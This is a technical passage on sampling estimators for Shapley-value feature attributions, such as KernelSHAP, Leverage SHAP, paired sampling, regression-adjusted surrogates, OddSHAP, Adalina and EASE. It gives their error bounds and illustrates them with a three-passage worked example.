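
SVARM uses each call to estimate attributions for many features by averaging scores. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, does the same by regression, fitting a simple additive function to the sampled scores and taking the coefficients as attributions. It became the most widely used sampling estimator, but until 2025 nobody had proved how many calls it needs.

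### Shapley values as a best fit

An additive function gives each feature a fixed worth x_i, so a coalition scores v(∅) plus the worths of its members. Few models behave like this, but the auditor can still look for the additive function that comes closest to v:

$$\min_x\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(S)\Big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big]^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

The weights w(S) are known as the Shapley kernel:

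$$w(S)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

Some papers multiply the kernel by n − 1, which doesn't change the solution. The weight would be infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match those two scores exactly. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the best-fitting x_i are the Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes this result geometrically, as a projection of v onto the additive functions with the right total.

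In the three-passage example, all six intermediate coalitions have weight 1/6, and the best fit gives 0.4 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.1 to C. These are the exact Shapley values, although the fitted function differs from four of the six scores by 0.4.

The proof relies on the symmetry of the kernel. Add up w(S) over all coalitions that contain both of two features, and the result is the same number c for every pair. For the coalitions that contain a single feature i, the sum is c + 1/n. When the auditor sets the derivatives of the weighted error to zero, the equation for feature i therefore contains x_i/n, the sum of w(S)v(S) over coalitions with i, and terms that are equal for all features. The constraint on the total fixes those common terms, which gives

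$$x_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(S)\big(n\,\mathbf 1[i\in S]-|S|\big)\,v(S)$$

Here **1**[i ∈ S] is 1 if S contains i and 0 otherwise. If S contains i, the coefficient of v(S) is 1/n divided by the number of ways to choose the other |S| − 1 members, which is the weight the Shapley formula gives to the score just after i joins. If S does not contain i, the coefficient is minus the weight the formula gives to the score just before i joins. So x_i = φ_i for any v, additive or not.

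### The KernelSHAP algorithm

An exact fit needs all 2^n scores, so KernelSHAP fits a sample:

1. Run the model on the fully masked input and on the full input to get v(∅) and v(N).
2. Draw a coalition size s between 1 and n − 1 with probability proportional to 1/(s(n − s)), then draw a random coalition of that size.
3. Run the model on it and record the score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.
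5. Find the worths that minimise the plain sum of squared errors over the sampled coalitions, subject to the same total as before.

Step 5 needs no weights because step 2 already draws each coalition in proportion to w(S). This rule favours coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With a hundred features, 19.5% of the draws have size 1 or 99, and only 0.4% have size 50. The sample must contain at least n − 1 different coalitions, or many sets of worths will fit it equally well.

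### Why removing the bias can make things worse

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, asked whether these estimates are unbiased. The regression solution uses the same sample to compute a matrix of how often each pair of features appears together and a vector of how high the scores are when each feature is present. The matrix and vector are each unbiased, but the solution multiplies the vector by the inverse of the matrix, and the expected value of that product is hard to calculate. They could prove only that KernelSHAP converges to the right answer as the sample grows.

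They also noticed that the matrix doesn't depend on the model. It follows from the sampling probabilities, so the auditor can calculate it exactly and estimate only the vector. The result, unbiased KernelSHAP, amounts to sampling the formula for x_i directly. With m sampled coalitions and H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k,

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\frac{2H_{n-1}}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\Big(\mathbf 1[i\in S_t]-\frac{|S_t|}{n}\Big)v(S_t)$$

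Using the exact matrix usually makes the estimate worse, though one would expect it to help. The table shows the estimate that a single call gives for passage A, whose true value is 0.4.

| Coalition drawn | v(S) | Best additive fit | Remainder | Unbiased estimate of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |
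| A, C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| B, C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

The last column averages 0.4, the correct value, but its variance is 1.31. The simple estimator that draws marginal contributions has a variance of 0.16 per draw, or 0.32 after adjusting for the two calls each draw needs. The variance of unbiased KernelSHAP is therefore about four times as high here.

Regression avoids most of this noise. If chance puts A into too many high-scoring coalitions, the sampled matrix has the same imbalance as the sampled vector, and the two largely cancel. Liu and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the error of KernelSHAP follows the same formula as that of the unbiased version, with the score v(S) replaced by the residual of the best additive fit. For passage A, the variance drops from 1.31 to 0.27. If v were exactly additive, the residual would be zero and KernelSHAP would return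 the exact values as soon as the sample determined them, while unbiased KernelSHAP would still be noisy.

Covert and Lee used each method 250 times to estimate the attributions for one prediction of a census income model. Nearly all the error in both methods came from variance, which was much lower for KernelSHAP, and KernelSHAP's bias was negligible. They recommended KernelSHAP for practical use even though it was harder to analyse.

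### Leverage scores and Leverage SHAP

Favouring very small and very large coalitions is a heuristic. Statistics has a more principled way of choosing which rows of a large regression to sample. A row's leverage score measures how strongly the row can pull the fit towards itself. It lies between 0 and 1, and over all rows the scores add up to the number of free coefficients. If X is the matrix of the regression and x_S its row for coalition S, the leverage score is

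$$\ell_S=x_S\,(X^\top X)^{+}\,x_S^\top$$

where the plus sign marks a generalised inverse. Computing this for 2^n rows would cost as much as the exact audit, but Musco and Witter found a shortcut. They first removed the constraint on the total by subtracting each row's average from its entries. The symmetry of the kernel then reduces the formula to

$$\ell_S=w(S)\,|S|\,(n-|S|)=\binom{n}{|S|}^{-1}$$

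The leverages of all coalitions of a given size sum to exactly 1, so Leverage SHAP samples by leverage by drawing a size uniformly from 1 to n − 1 and then a random coalition of that size. Because these sampling probabilities don't match the kernel weights, it weights each squared error in the fit in proportion to 1/(s(n − s)), where s is the coalition size. The full algorithm also evaluates each coalition together with its complement and never draws the same coalition twice.

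Musco and Witter prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted squared error of the resulting fit is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The expected number of calls is of the order of

$$n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

In the worst case, no sampling method can solve general least-squares problems with n coefficients using fewer than n/ε samples, so there is little room to reduce the sample count.

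A nearly optimal fit can still have misleading coefficients. In the three-passage example, suppose an estimator returned 0.53 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.1 for C. The weighted squared error would be only about 10% above the minimum, yet A would get nearly twice as much credit as the identical passage B. Musco and Witter therefore add a corollary about the attributions themselves:

$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

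The double bars denote the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The number γ is the weighted squared error left by the best additive fit, divided by the part the fit explains, not counting an equal share for every feature. On four small tabular datasets, γ was below 1 for at least three quarters of the inputs. For the three passages it is 5.3, because an additive function describes duplicated evidence badly. Audits of overlapping documents may therefore need more calls than the tabular results suggest. The auditor cannot check whether γ is high, because calculating it requires the score of every coalition.

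The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover the released code, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance so that the audit uses exactly its budget. In the theorem, these numbers are random. Musco and Witter believe the guarantee still holds but have not proved it.

### A theorem that covers KernelSHAP itself

Until recently, the theory of KernelSHAP covered only very large samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) restates one such result: the estimates become normally distributed as the number of sampled coalitions goes to infinity. It tests this on four features and excludes samples that don't determine all the coefficients. The earlier objection to relying on the central limit theorem also applies here.

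Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025) closed this gap in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*. Their theorem bounds the length of the whole error vector and holds for any sampling rule that gives every intermediate coalition some chance of being drawn. It covers both regression on the sampled coalitions, as in KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP, and direct averaging, as in unbiased KernelSHAP.

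Let q_s be the probability of drawing size s, and let M_s(f) be the average of f(S)² over all coalitions of that size. For rules that draw a size and then a random coalition, the variance term in the theorem becomes

$$V(f)=n\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{M_s(f)}{q_s\,s\,(n-s)}$$

Direct averaging keeps the total error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{V(v)}{\delta\varepsilon^2}$$

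This is Chebyshev's inequality applied to the whole vector. For regression, let r(S) be the remainder that the best additive fit leaves. The required number of calls is then of the order of

$$\frac{V(r)}{\delta\varepsilon^2}+\eta\log\frac n\delta,\qquad \eta=\max_s\frac1{q_s}$$

As in the first-order analysis, the remainder replaces the score. The extra term arises because the matrix is sampled, and the sample must be large enough for this matrix to resemble the true one in every direction. With a hundred features and δ = 0.05, this requires roughly 9,000 calls for leverage sampling and 23,000 for kernel sampling under the constants in the proof, before the other term is added.

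The formula for V also shows which sampling rule suits which model. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues compare the kernel and leverage rules with their geometric mean. The table gives V for n = 100 when the mean square M_s is 1 at the sizes named and 0 elsewhere.

| Sampling rule | q_s proportional to | Size 1 only | Size 50 only | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 1/(s(n − s)) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 1,025 |
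| Intermediate | 1/√(s(n − s)) | 28.6 | 5.7 | 812 |
| Leverage | the same for all sizes | 100 | 4.0 | 1,025 |

Kernel sampling works best when most of the variation is in nearly empty or nearly full inputs, and leverage sampling works best when it is between those extremes. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues prove that kernel sampling is at most a factor of order log n worse than leverage sampling and can be better by a factor of almost n. The intermediate rule is at most a constant factor worse than leverage sampling and can be better by a factor of order √n. It looks like the safest choice for an auditor who doesn't know where the variation lies.

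An auditor still can't use the theorem to set a budget, because V(r) depends on the scores of all coalitions. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot calculate the bounds. The main term is also proportional to 1/δ, so raising the confidence from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five.

### A bound the auditor can calculate

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a guarantee that needs only a limit on the scores. It applies to direct averaging with the intermediate rule. If |v(S)| ≤ C for every coalition, the total error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

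$$m\ \ge\ \frac{4\,n\,D^*C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac2\delta$$

Earlier proofs bounded each feature's error separately by ε/√n and then applied a union bound, which introduces a factor of log n. Li and colleagues instead use a concentration inequality for whole vectors that doesn't depend on the number of features. It replaces 1/δ with its logarithm, as Hoeffding's inequality does for single numbers.

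The constant D\* comes from the formula for V. If every squared score equals its upper limit C², then V is nC² times

$$D(q)=\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{q_s\,s\,(n-s)}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum is smallest when q_s is proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). The intermediate rule is therefore the best one against the worst case, and its constant is

$$D^*=\left(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\right)^2$$

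For n = 100, the sum in brackets is 2.849, so D\* is 8.12. As n grows, D\* approaches π² (about 9.87), so the number of calls grows almost in proportion to n.

Suppose v is a probability and the auditor wants a total error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Subtracting 0.5 from every score lowers C from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the Shapley values unchanged. For a hundred features, the bound is 4 · 100 · 8.12 · 0.25/0.01 · ln 40, or about 300,000 calls. At one second per call, that takes three and a half days. Without the subtraction, the bound would be 1.2 million calls.

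| Features n | D\* | Calls for a total error of 0.1 | Exact calculation, calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.89 | 18,000 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 8.12 | 300,000 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 9.30 | 3.4 million | about 10³⁰¹ |

With a hundred features and ε = 0.05, the bound requires 1.2 million calls, compared with 66 million for the whole-vector guarantee of Jia and colleagues. The logarithm makes little difference at 95% confidence, where it reduces the number of calls from 406,000 under Chebyshev's inequality to 300,000. At 99.9% confidence, it reduces the number from 20 million to about 620,000.

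The bound is still pessimistic because it assumes that every score is at one end of its range. Li and colleagues also give a formula for the mean squared error, which depends on the average squared score instead of the largest. In the worst case, the root mean squared total error falls to 0.1 after about 20,000 calls. If the centred scores are typically only 0.1 from zero, about 800 calls are enough. An auditor can't guarantee that figure without knowing the average squared score over all coalitions.

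The bound doesn't cover standard KernelSHAP, because it uses regression and a different sampling rule. It also doesn't cover the adaptive algorithm the paper is named after, which estimates the best constant to subtract from the scores. That algorithm has its own guarantee, but larger constants raise the number of calls for a hundred features to 3.2 million.

### From the whole vector to one named feature

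A guarantee that the total error is at most 0.1 can be weak. If a hundred features each have a Shapley value of 0.01, the vector of true values has length 0.1, so an estimator that returned 0 for every feature would satisfy the guarantee. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the error is spread evenly across features. All of it could fall on one feature, so that a feature with a value of 0.1 appears in the report as 0, even though the average squared error per feature is small.

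The whole-vector bound implies that no individual error exceeds ε, but it is an inefficient way to guarantee this. Limiting the error to 0.05 on each of a hundred features takes 1.2 million calls under this bound, compared with 260,000 under SVARM's guarantee.

If the question concerns one feature chosen in advance, the auditor can go back to the variance. Under the intermediate rule, all features are equally likely to fall into a sampled coalition, so the variance that one call contributes to any single estimate is at most D\*C². For a hundred features this is 2.03, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

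$$m\ \ge\ \frac{D^*C^2}{\delta\varepsilon^2}=\frac{2.03}{0.05\cdot0.01}\approx4{,}060$$

for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. Since D\* never exceeds π², fewer than 5,000 calls are enough for any number of features.

Sampling marginal contributions for that feature alone would work just as well, because their variance is at most 1 and 2,000 draws at two calls each give the same guarantee. In the worst case, sharing calls across features has no advantage for a single feature. Sharing helps when the auditor wants attributions for many features from the same calls, or when an additive function fits v well enough for regression to remove most of the variance.

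The limit of about 4,000 calls no longer applies if the auditor picks the feature after seeing the estimates, for example because it had the highest one. The guarantee then has to hold for all features at once. Even for one feature, keeping the error to at most 0.01 takes 406,000 calls. A value close to 0 doesn't prove that the feature had no influence, because a feature that raises the score by 0.5 in half of the contexts and lowers it by 0.5 in the other half has a Shapley value of 0.

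### Why relative error is out of reach

Musco and Witter show that no efficient method can, in general, guarantee accuracy relative to the true value, for example that every estimate is within a factor of two of it. An auditor might prefer such a guarantee because it would distinguish small influences from zero.

The argument compares two value functions. The first is 0 for every coalition, so all its Shapley values are 0. The second is 0 for every coalition except one, whose members have nonzero Shapley values. An estimate within a factor of two must be exactly 0 for the first function and nonzero for the second, so computing it requires determining whether the exceptional coalition exists. An estimator that can only run the model may have to try all 2^n inputs to do this.

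The difficulty remains even with access to the model's internals. If v is available as a Boolean circuit, deciding whether any input produces a nonzero output is the circuit satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. No one knows an efficient algorithm for any NP-complete problem.

The influences that make the problem hard can be extremely small. If the exceptional coalition has 50 of 100 features and a score of 1, each member has a Shapley value of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. An auditor who only cares about values above a threshold can avoid the problem by bounding absolute error. An absolute error of at most 0.01 is a relative error of at most 10% for any feature with a value of at least 0.1. For smaller values, the auditor can report an upper limit but can't certify that the value is 0.

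## How variance reduction lowers the error

The guarantees for permutation sampling and regression cover the worst value function within a given range, whereas mean squared error describes the one under audit. For these estimators, mean squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, so a method that halves it also halves the number of calls needed for the same accuracy. An auditor can lower it without making more calls by cancelling variation in the scores that doesn't affect the attributions, or by subtracting variation that a simpler function predicts.

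### Paired sampling

Paired sampling evaluates every sampled coalition S together with its complement N∖S. Covert and Lee proposed it for KernelSHAP, and most leading estimators now use it. For several years, though, nobody could explain why it worked so well on models in general.

The explanation starts by splitting the value function into an odd and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}2,\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}2$$

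Swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses the fact that Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the regression formula for x_i, v(S) has the coefficient w(S)(n·**1**[i ∈ S] − |S|), and the complement has the same coefficient with the opposite sign. The even part cancels because it is equal for the two coalitions.

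For the three passages the split looks like this:

| S | Complement | Scores | Odd part at S | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0 and 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| A | B, C | 0.8 and 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| B | A, C | 0.8 and 0.9 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| C | A, B | 0.1 and 0.8 | −0.35 | 0.45 |

Apart from a constant, the odd part is exactly additive here. The overlap between A and B, which no additive function can describe, lies entirely in the even part. Each pair therefore gives one exact attribution:

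$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\big[v(N)-v(\varnothing)+v(\{A\})-v(\{B,C\})\big]=\tfrac12(0.9+0.8-0.9)=0.4$$

The last pair in the table gives 0.1 for C in the same way, which leaves 0.4 for B. Two pairs and the two endpoints are enough, for a total of six calls. Without pairing, KernelSHAP might draw only the three single passages. A and B each score 0.8 alone, but the three fitted values must sum to 0.9, so the best fit would be 0.53 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.17 for C.

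When three passages carry the same evidence, pairing alone does not remove the error from their overlap, because overlap among three features has an odd component. If the evidence is worth 0.8 and nothing else matters, each passage has a Shapley value of 0.267, but two pairs would give 0.4 to two of the passages and 0 to the third.

### Why pairing helps regression

KernelSHAP minimises a sum of squared errors. On a paired sample, the products of odd and even terms cancel within each pair, so the problem separates into one regression for the odd part and one for the even part. Only the odd regression affects the attributions. Without pairing, a chance imbalance in the sample lets variation in the even part distort the attributions.

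Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) had found a special case of this in *PolySHAP*, which extends KernelSHAP with terms for interactions, meaning joint effects of two or more features. They proved that KernelSHAP on a paired sample gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a fit that also includes every interaction between two features, provided the sample is large enough to determine the larger fit. With a hundred features, the larger fit has 5,050 coefficients and KernelSHAP has 100. Michael Mayer and Mario Wüthrich had earlier shown that paired KernelSHAP is exact if v has no interactions among three or more features.

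Fumagalli and colleagues noticed that fits up to third order and fits up to fourth order also agreed on paired samples, and conjectured that the same holds for every odd order and the next even one. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture. Going from an odd order to the next even one adds only even functions, which the Shapley value ignores. With paired samples, an auditor who wants to improve on KernelSHAP by modelling interactions therefore has to include third-order interactions.

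### When pairing does not help

The drawback of pairing is that the second call in each pair is not an independent draw. Covert and Lee proved that, for any value function, pairing does not add noise to the averages from which unbiased KernelSHAP computes its attributions. They needed an extra condition to prove the same for the attributions themselves.

Li and colleagues give an exact condition for direct averaging. Let φ° be the vector of attributions after subtracting an equal share of v(N) − v(∅) from each. Under the intermediate sampling rule, the expected squared error summed over all features is

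$$\frac{nD^*\,\mathbb E[v(S)^2]-\lVert\phi^\circ\rVert^2}{m}$$

without pairing, and with pairing it is

$$\frac{nD^*\big(\mathbb E[v(S)^2]-\mathbb E[v(S)\,v(N\setminus S)]\big)-2\lVert\phi^\circ\rVert^2}{m}$$

Pairing lowers the error if and only if

$$nD^*\,\mathbb E[v(S)\,v(N\setminus S)]+\lVert\phi^\circ\rVert^2>0$$

This always holds if the scores never change sign, as with probabilities. For the three passages, pairing reduces the total error from 3.49/m to 0.39/m.

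Pairing removes the error from the even part of the value function and doubles the error from the odd part. The worst case is a purely odd value function, such as a score that is 0.5 when one decisive document is present and −0.5 when it is absent. The second call in each pair then repeats the first with the sign reversed, so it adds no information and the error doubles.

A constant is an even function, so much of the gain for positive scores comes from removing their average level. An auditor who has already subtracted the average has less to gain. Pairing then helps only if

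$$nD^*\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(v(S),v(N\setminus S)\big)+\lVert\phi^\circ\rVert^2>0$$

The covariance tends to be negative when v is close to additive, because when a coalition contains the influential features, its complement lacks them.

Regression avoids part of this problem because it has already accounted for the additive part of v. The effect of pairing then depends on whether the remainder is mostly even or odd. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* notes that pairing is not guaranteed to help regression, since it halves the number of effectively independent rows, but unpaired samples gave larger errors on every dataset in its comparison. Pairing is a sensible default for regression, but an auditor who uses direct averaging should check the condition on the sampled pairs.

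### Surrogates and regression adjustment

A surrogate is a simple function f that approximates v and whose Shapley values are cheap to compute exactly. Shapley values are additive across functions, so for any f

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

The auditor computes the first term exactly and estimates only the second by sampling. Let a_i(S) be the coefficient of v(S) in the Shapley formula, which is positive if S contains i and negative otherwise, and let q(S) be the probability of drawing S. The estimate is

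$$\hat\phi_i=\phi_i(f)+\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^m\frac{a_i(S_t)}{q(S_t)}\big[v(S_t)-f(S_t)\big]$$

Regression adjustment is an application of control variates that uses a function f to approximate the value function v. The estimate is unbiased however poor the approximation, provided f is chosen independently of the sampled calls. The quality of f affects only the variance, which depends on the residual v − f instead of on v. If the sampling rule leaves out the empty and full coalitions, the estimate includes their exact terms.

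Suppose the surrogate for the three passages is a small decision tree that returns 0.8 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. Its Shapley values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The residual is 0.1 whenever C is present, so it is small and varies little. For passage A, the variance of a single-call estimate falls from 1.31 with unbiased KernelSHAP to 0.0089.

Without the correction, an auditor would report the tree's own Shapley values, which give C a value of 0. If the tree is too small to include C, this bias of −0.1 remains at any budget, and the estimates look stable because every run produces the same tree. With the correction, C's estimate averages its true value, 0.1.

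### Regression MSR

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, turned this identity into a general method called Regression MSR. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because every call contributes to the estimate for every feature. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw m coalitions, run the model on them and divide the results into k parts.
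2. For each part, fit a surrogate to the calls in all the other parts.
3. Compute the surrogate's Shapley values exactly.
4. Correct them with the weighted average of the residuals in the part that was left out.
5. Average the k corrected estimates.

Holding out part of the data in this way is called cross-fitting. A flexible surrogate fits its own training calls closely, so its residuals on those calls are too small. A correction based on them would be too weak and would leave the estimate close to the surrogate's biased value. With k = 10, each surrogate is trained on 90% of the calls, and every call still contributes to a correction.

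Witter and colleagues prove that the cross-fitted estimates are unbiased. When

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{k^2n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

the total squared error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most ε times a weighted squared residual of the worst of the k surrogates. The factor k² makes this requirement a hundred times stricter for k = 10 than for a surrogate fixed in advance. It is what results from treating each part separately, with m/k calls and a failure probability of δ/k.

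The recommended surrogate is an ensemble of decision trees built with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Exact Shapley values for such ensembles take little compute. The same method works for Banzhaf values, because they too are additive across functions. A smaller language model could also serve as f if it needs so little compute that it can be run far more often than the audited model.

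If the surrogate is linear and the auditor fits and corrects it on the same calls, the correction for Shapley values is exactly zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP. The correction is zero because its weights are proportional to the variables in the least-squares fit, and the residuals are uncorrelated with those variables. This explains why KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP need no separate correction, and why cross-fitting made little difference for linear surrogates in Witter and colleagues' experiments but usually lowered the error for trees.

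### Polynomial and Fourier surrogates

PolySHAP also avoids a separate correction. It fits

$$f(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{T}\alpha_T\,\mathbf 1[T\subseteq S]$$

where T ranges over all single features and a chosen set of interactions. The fit uses the Shapley kernel and the same constraint on the total as KernelSHAP. Each interaction's coefficient is then divided equally among its members:

$$\phi_i(f)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\alpha_T}{|T|}$$

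For the three passages, the coefficients are 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.8 for A and B together. Passage A therefore gets 0.8 − 0.8/2 = 0.4.

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that a fit to all coalitions returns the exact Shapley values of v whichever interactions the auditor includes. KernelSHAP projects v onto the additive functions, and projecting v onto the polynomials first gives the same result. Leaving out an important interaction therefore makes the estimates noisier, but they still converge, which is the advantage over an uncorrected tree.

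The number of interaction terms limits PolySHAP. A hundred features have 4,950 interactions of two features and 161,700 of three, and the fit needs more model calls than it has coefficients. The computing time also grows with the square of the number of coefficients. PolySHAP can include just some of the terms of an order, for example n·log C(n,3) of the third-order terms, or about 1,200 for a hundred features, but the auditor doesn't know beforehand which terms matter.

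OddSHAP, the method of *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, selects them from the data. It uses Fourier functions, which equal 1 or −1 depending on whether S contains an even or odd number of the features in T:

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

Such a function is odd exactly when T has an odd number of members, so the auditor can simply leave out every term of even order. The method has four steps:

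1. Draw coalitions in pairs and run the model on both members of each pair.
2. Fit an ensemble of decision trees and find its largest Fourier terms of odd order.
3. Compute (v(S) − v(N∖S))/2 for each pair, and fit these differences with all the single-feature terms plus the selected interactions.
4. Convert the fitted coefficients β_T into Shapley values:

$$\hat\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\ |T|\text{ odd}}\frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

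By default, the fit uses ten calls per coefficient, so with a hundred features and 10,000 calls it has 1,000 coefficients, 900 of them for interactions. The trees only determine which interactions to include, and the regression estimates their size. A poor selection therefore raises the variance but doesn't leave a permanent bias, because the fit always includes the single-feature terms.

### One error formula for many estimators

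Liu and colleagues show that these methods have more in common than their algorithms suggest. Weighted averages, stratified averages and regressions all have the same leading error term:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\big]\approx\frac1m\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left[\frac{a_i(S)}{q(S)}\big(v(S)-f(S)\big)\right]$$

The sampling rule q and the surrogate f determine the size of the error. The surrogate may be explicit, as in Regression MSR, or implicit in how the estimator uses its scores. The surrogate is 0 for unbiased KernelSHAP, the best additive fit for KernelSHAP, and the true mean score of each group of coalitions for Stratified SVARM.

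The formula allows a direct comparison for passage A. With three features, the kernel, leverage and intermediate rules all draw the six intermediate coalitions with equal probability, so only the surrogate differs.

| Surrogate f | Estimator | Leading variance for one call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unbiased KernelSHAP | 1.31 |
| Best additive fit | KernelSHAP | 0.27 |
| Average score, 0.717 | Adalina | 0.088 |
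| Average for coalitions of the same size with or without A | Stratified averages | 0.042 |
| 0.8 if A or B is present, otherwise 0 | Regression adjustment with a tree | 0.0089 |

A constant does better than an additive function in this example because KernelSHAP's fit has to match the scores of the empty and full inputs exactly. This leaves residuals that are never negative and average 0.267. Subtracting that average as well would reduce the variance from 0.27 to 0.053. KernelSHAP's fit gives coefficients that are Shapley values, but it does not minimise the variance. Pairing has a similar effect to subtracting the average, since it cancels any constant, and in this example it reduces KernelSHAP's error to zero.

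Liu and colleagues prove that the approximation is accurate once m is of the order of n log² n for Stratified SVARM and Leverage SHAP, or n log⁴ n for KernelSHAP. For a hundred features, that is about 2,100 and 45,000 respectively, ignoring the proofs' unspecified constants. The approximation may be good at much smaller m, but for an audit of a few hundred calls the formula is only a guide to which design is likely to do better.

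### Adalina's adaptive step

Adalina uses the simplest useful surrogate, a constant γ, which has no effect on the Shapley values. Under the intermediate rule, the summed error becomes

$$\frac{nD^*\,\mathbb E[(v(S)-\gamma)^2]-\lVert\phi^\circ\rVert^2}{m}$$

The best γ is the average score of coalitions drawn by the audit's sampling rule. The algorithm can therefore estimate γ from the scores it computes during the audit, without a pilot sample. It stores only two vectors of length n and the running average.

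Subtracting a constant from the scores can greatly reduce the number of model calls needed. Suppose a language model gives its original answer a probability of about 0.9 on most masked inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting the average lowers the mean squared score from 0.82 to 0.01. With a hundred features, reducing the root mean squared total error to 0.1 would take about 67,000 calls without the subtraction and about 800 with the ideal constant.

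Using an estimated constant adds at most

$$\frac{6nD^*C^2}{m(m-1)}$$

to the expected squared error, where C is the limit on the scores. For C = 1 and 2,000 calls this is 0.0012, compared with about 0.0041 from sampling. At 800 calls the extra term could be 0.0076, which is no longer negligible.

Drawing Adalina's coalitions in pairs cancels the benefit of the adaptive step, because pairing already removes every constant. Li and colleagues suggest applying the algorithm to the odd part of v instead. But the odd part averages 0 under a symmetric sampling rule, so a constant should have little left to remove.

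Subtracting a constant isn't always enough. In Li and colleagues' experiments, unbiased KernelSHAP sometimes estimated Shapley values much more accurately when it subtracted a multiple of the coalition size. They prove that subtracting any function of size alone leaves the expected estimate unchanged, so an auditor could subtract the average score for each size. For the three passages, this would lower the total error from 0.41/m to 0.27/m.

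### EASE

Most estimators fix the sampling rule before the first call and fit the surrogate by a standard criterion. Liu and colleagues propose choosing both to minimise the leading error term. Their estimator, EASE, works in two stages:

1. Spend about 20% of the budget on a pilot sample drawn with a standard rule.
2. Fit a surrogate to the pilot, find the sampling probabilities that minimise the estimated error, and alternate between the two steps three times.
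3. Draw the remaining coalitions with the new probabilities.
4. Fit surrogates and correct them by cross-fitting, with the calls divided into two halves.

The circularity is the reason for the pilot. The best sampling rule depends on where the surrogate fits badly, which the auditor can learn only from scores. To keep the problem manageable, EASE gives all coalitions of the same size the same probability. If M_s is the mean squared residual at size s, the best probability of drawing that size satisfies

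$$q_s\ \propto\ \sqrt{\frac{M_s}{s(n-s)}}$$

The adapted rule is Neyman allocation applied to the residuals instead of the scores. Suppose there are a hundred features, and the surrogate's errors are typically 0.3 for coalitions of fewer than ten features and 0.05 for all others. The intermediate rule assigns 17% of its calls to the small coalitions, while the adapted rule assigns them 55% and roughly halves the variance. If the residuals are equally large at every size, the two rules are the same and the pilot has no benefit.

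EASE also weights the squared errors when it fits the surrogate, so that coalitions with more influence on the attributions count more. Under the intermediate rule, all coalitions get the same weight, so ordinary least squares is close to ideal. The weighting becomes useful when the sampling rule differs from the intermediate one.

In tests on constructed value functions, EASE's advantage over Regression MSR narrowed as a simple surrogate explained more of the variation. Results changed little as the pilot's share of the budget varied from 10% to 40%. As with any Neyman allocation, the pilot can miss a rare but large effect, so every size should keep a minimum sampling probability.

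### Rich surrogates at small budgets

The error formula makes it look as if the most flexible surrogate is always best, but it describes a surrogate that already fits as well as its type allows. In practice the auditor has to fit it to the same limited calls. A rule of thumb from ordinary regression shows the cost. If the best possible fit with p coefficients leaves a mean squared residual R, a fit to m calls leaves about R/(1 − p/m) on new coalitions. Suppose an additive surrogate with 100 coefficients has R = 0.01 and one with 1,000 coefficients has R = 0.004:

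| Calls m | Additive surrogate | Surrogate with interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 1,600 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |

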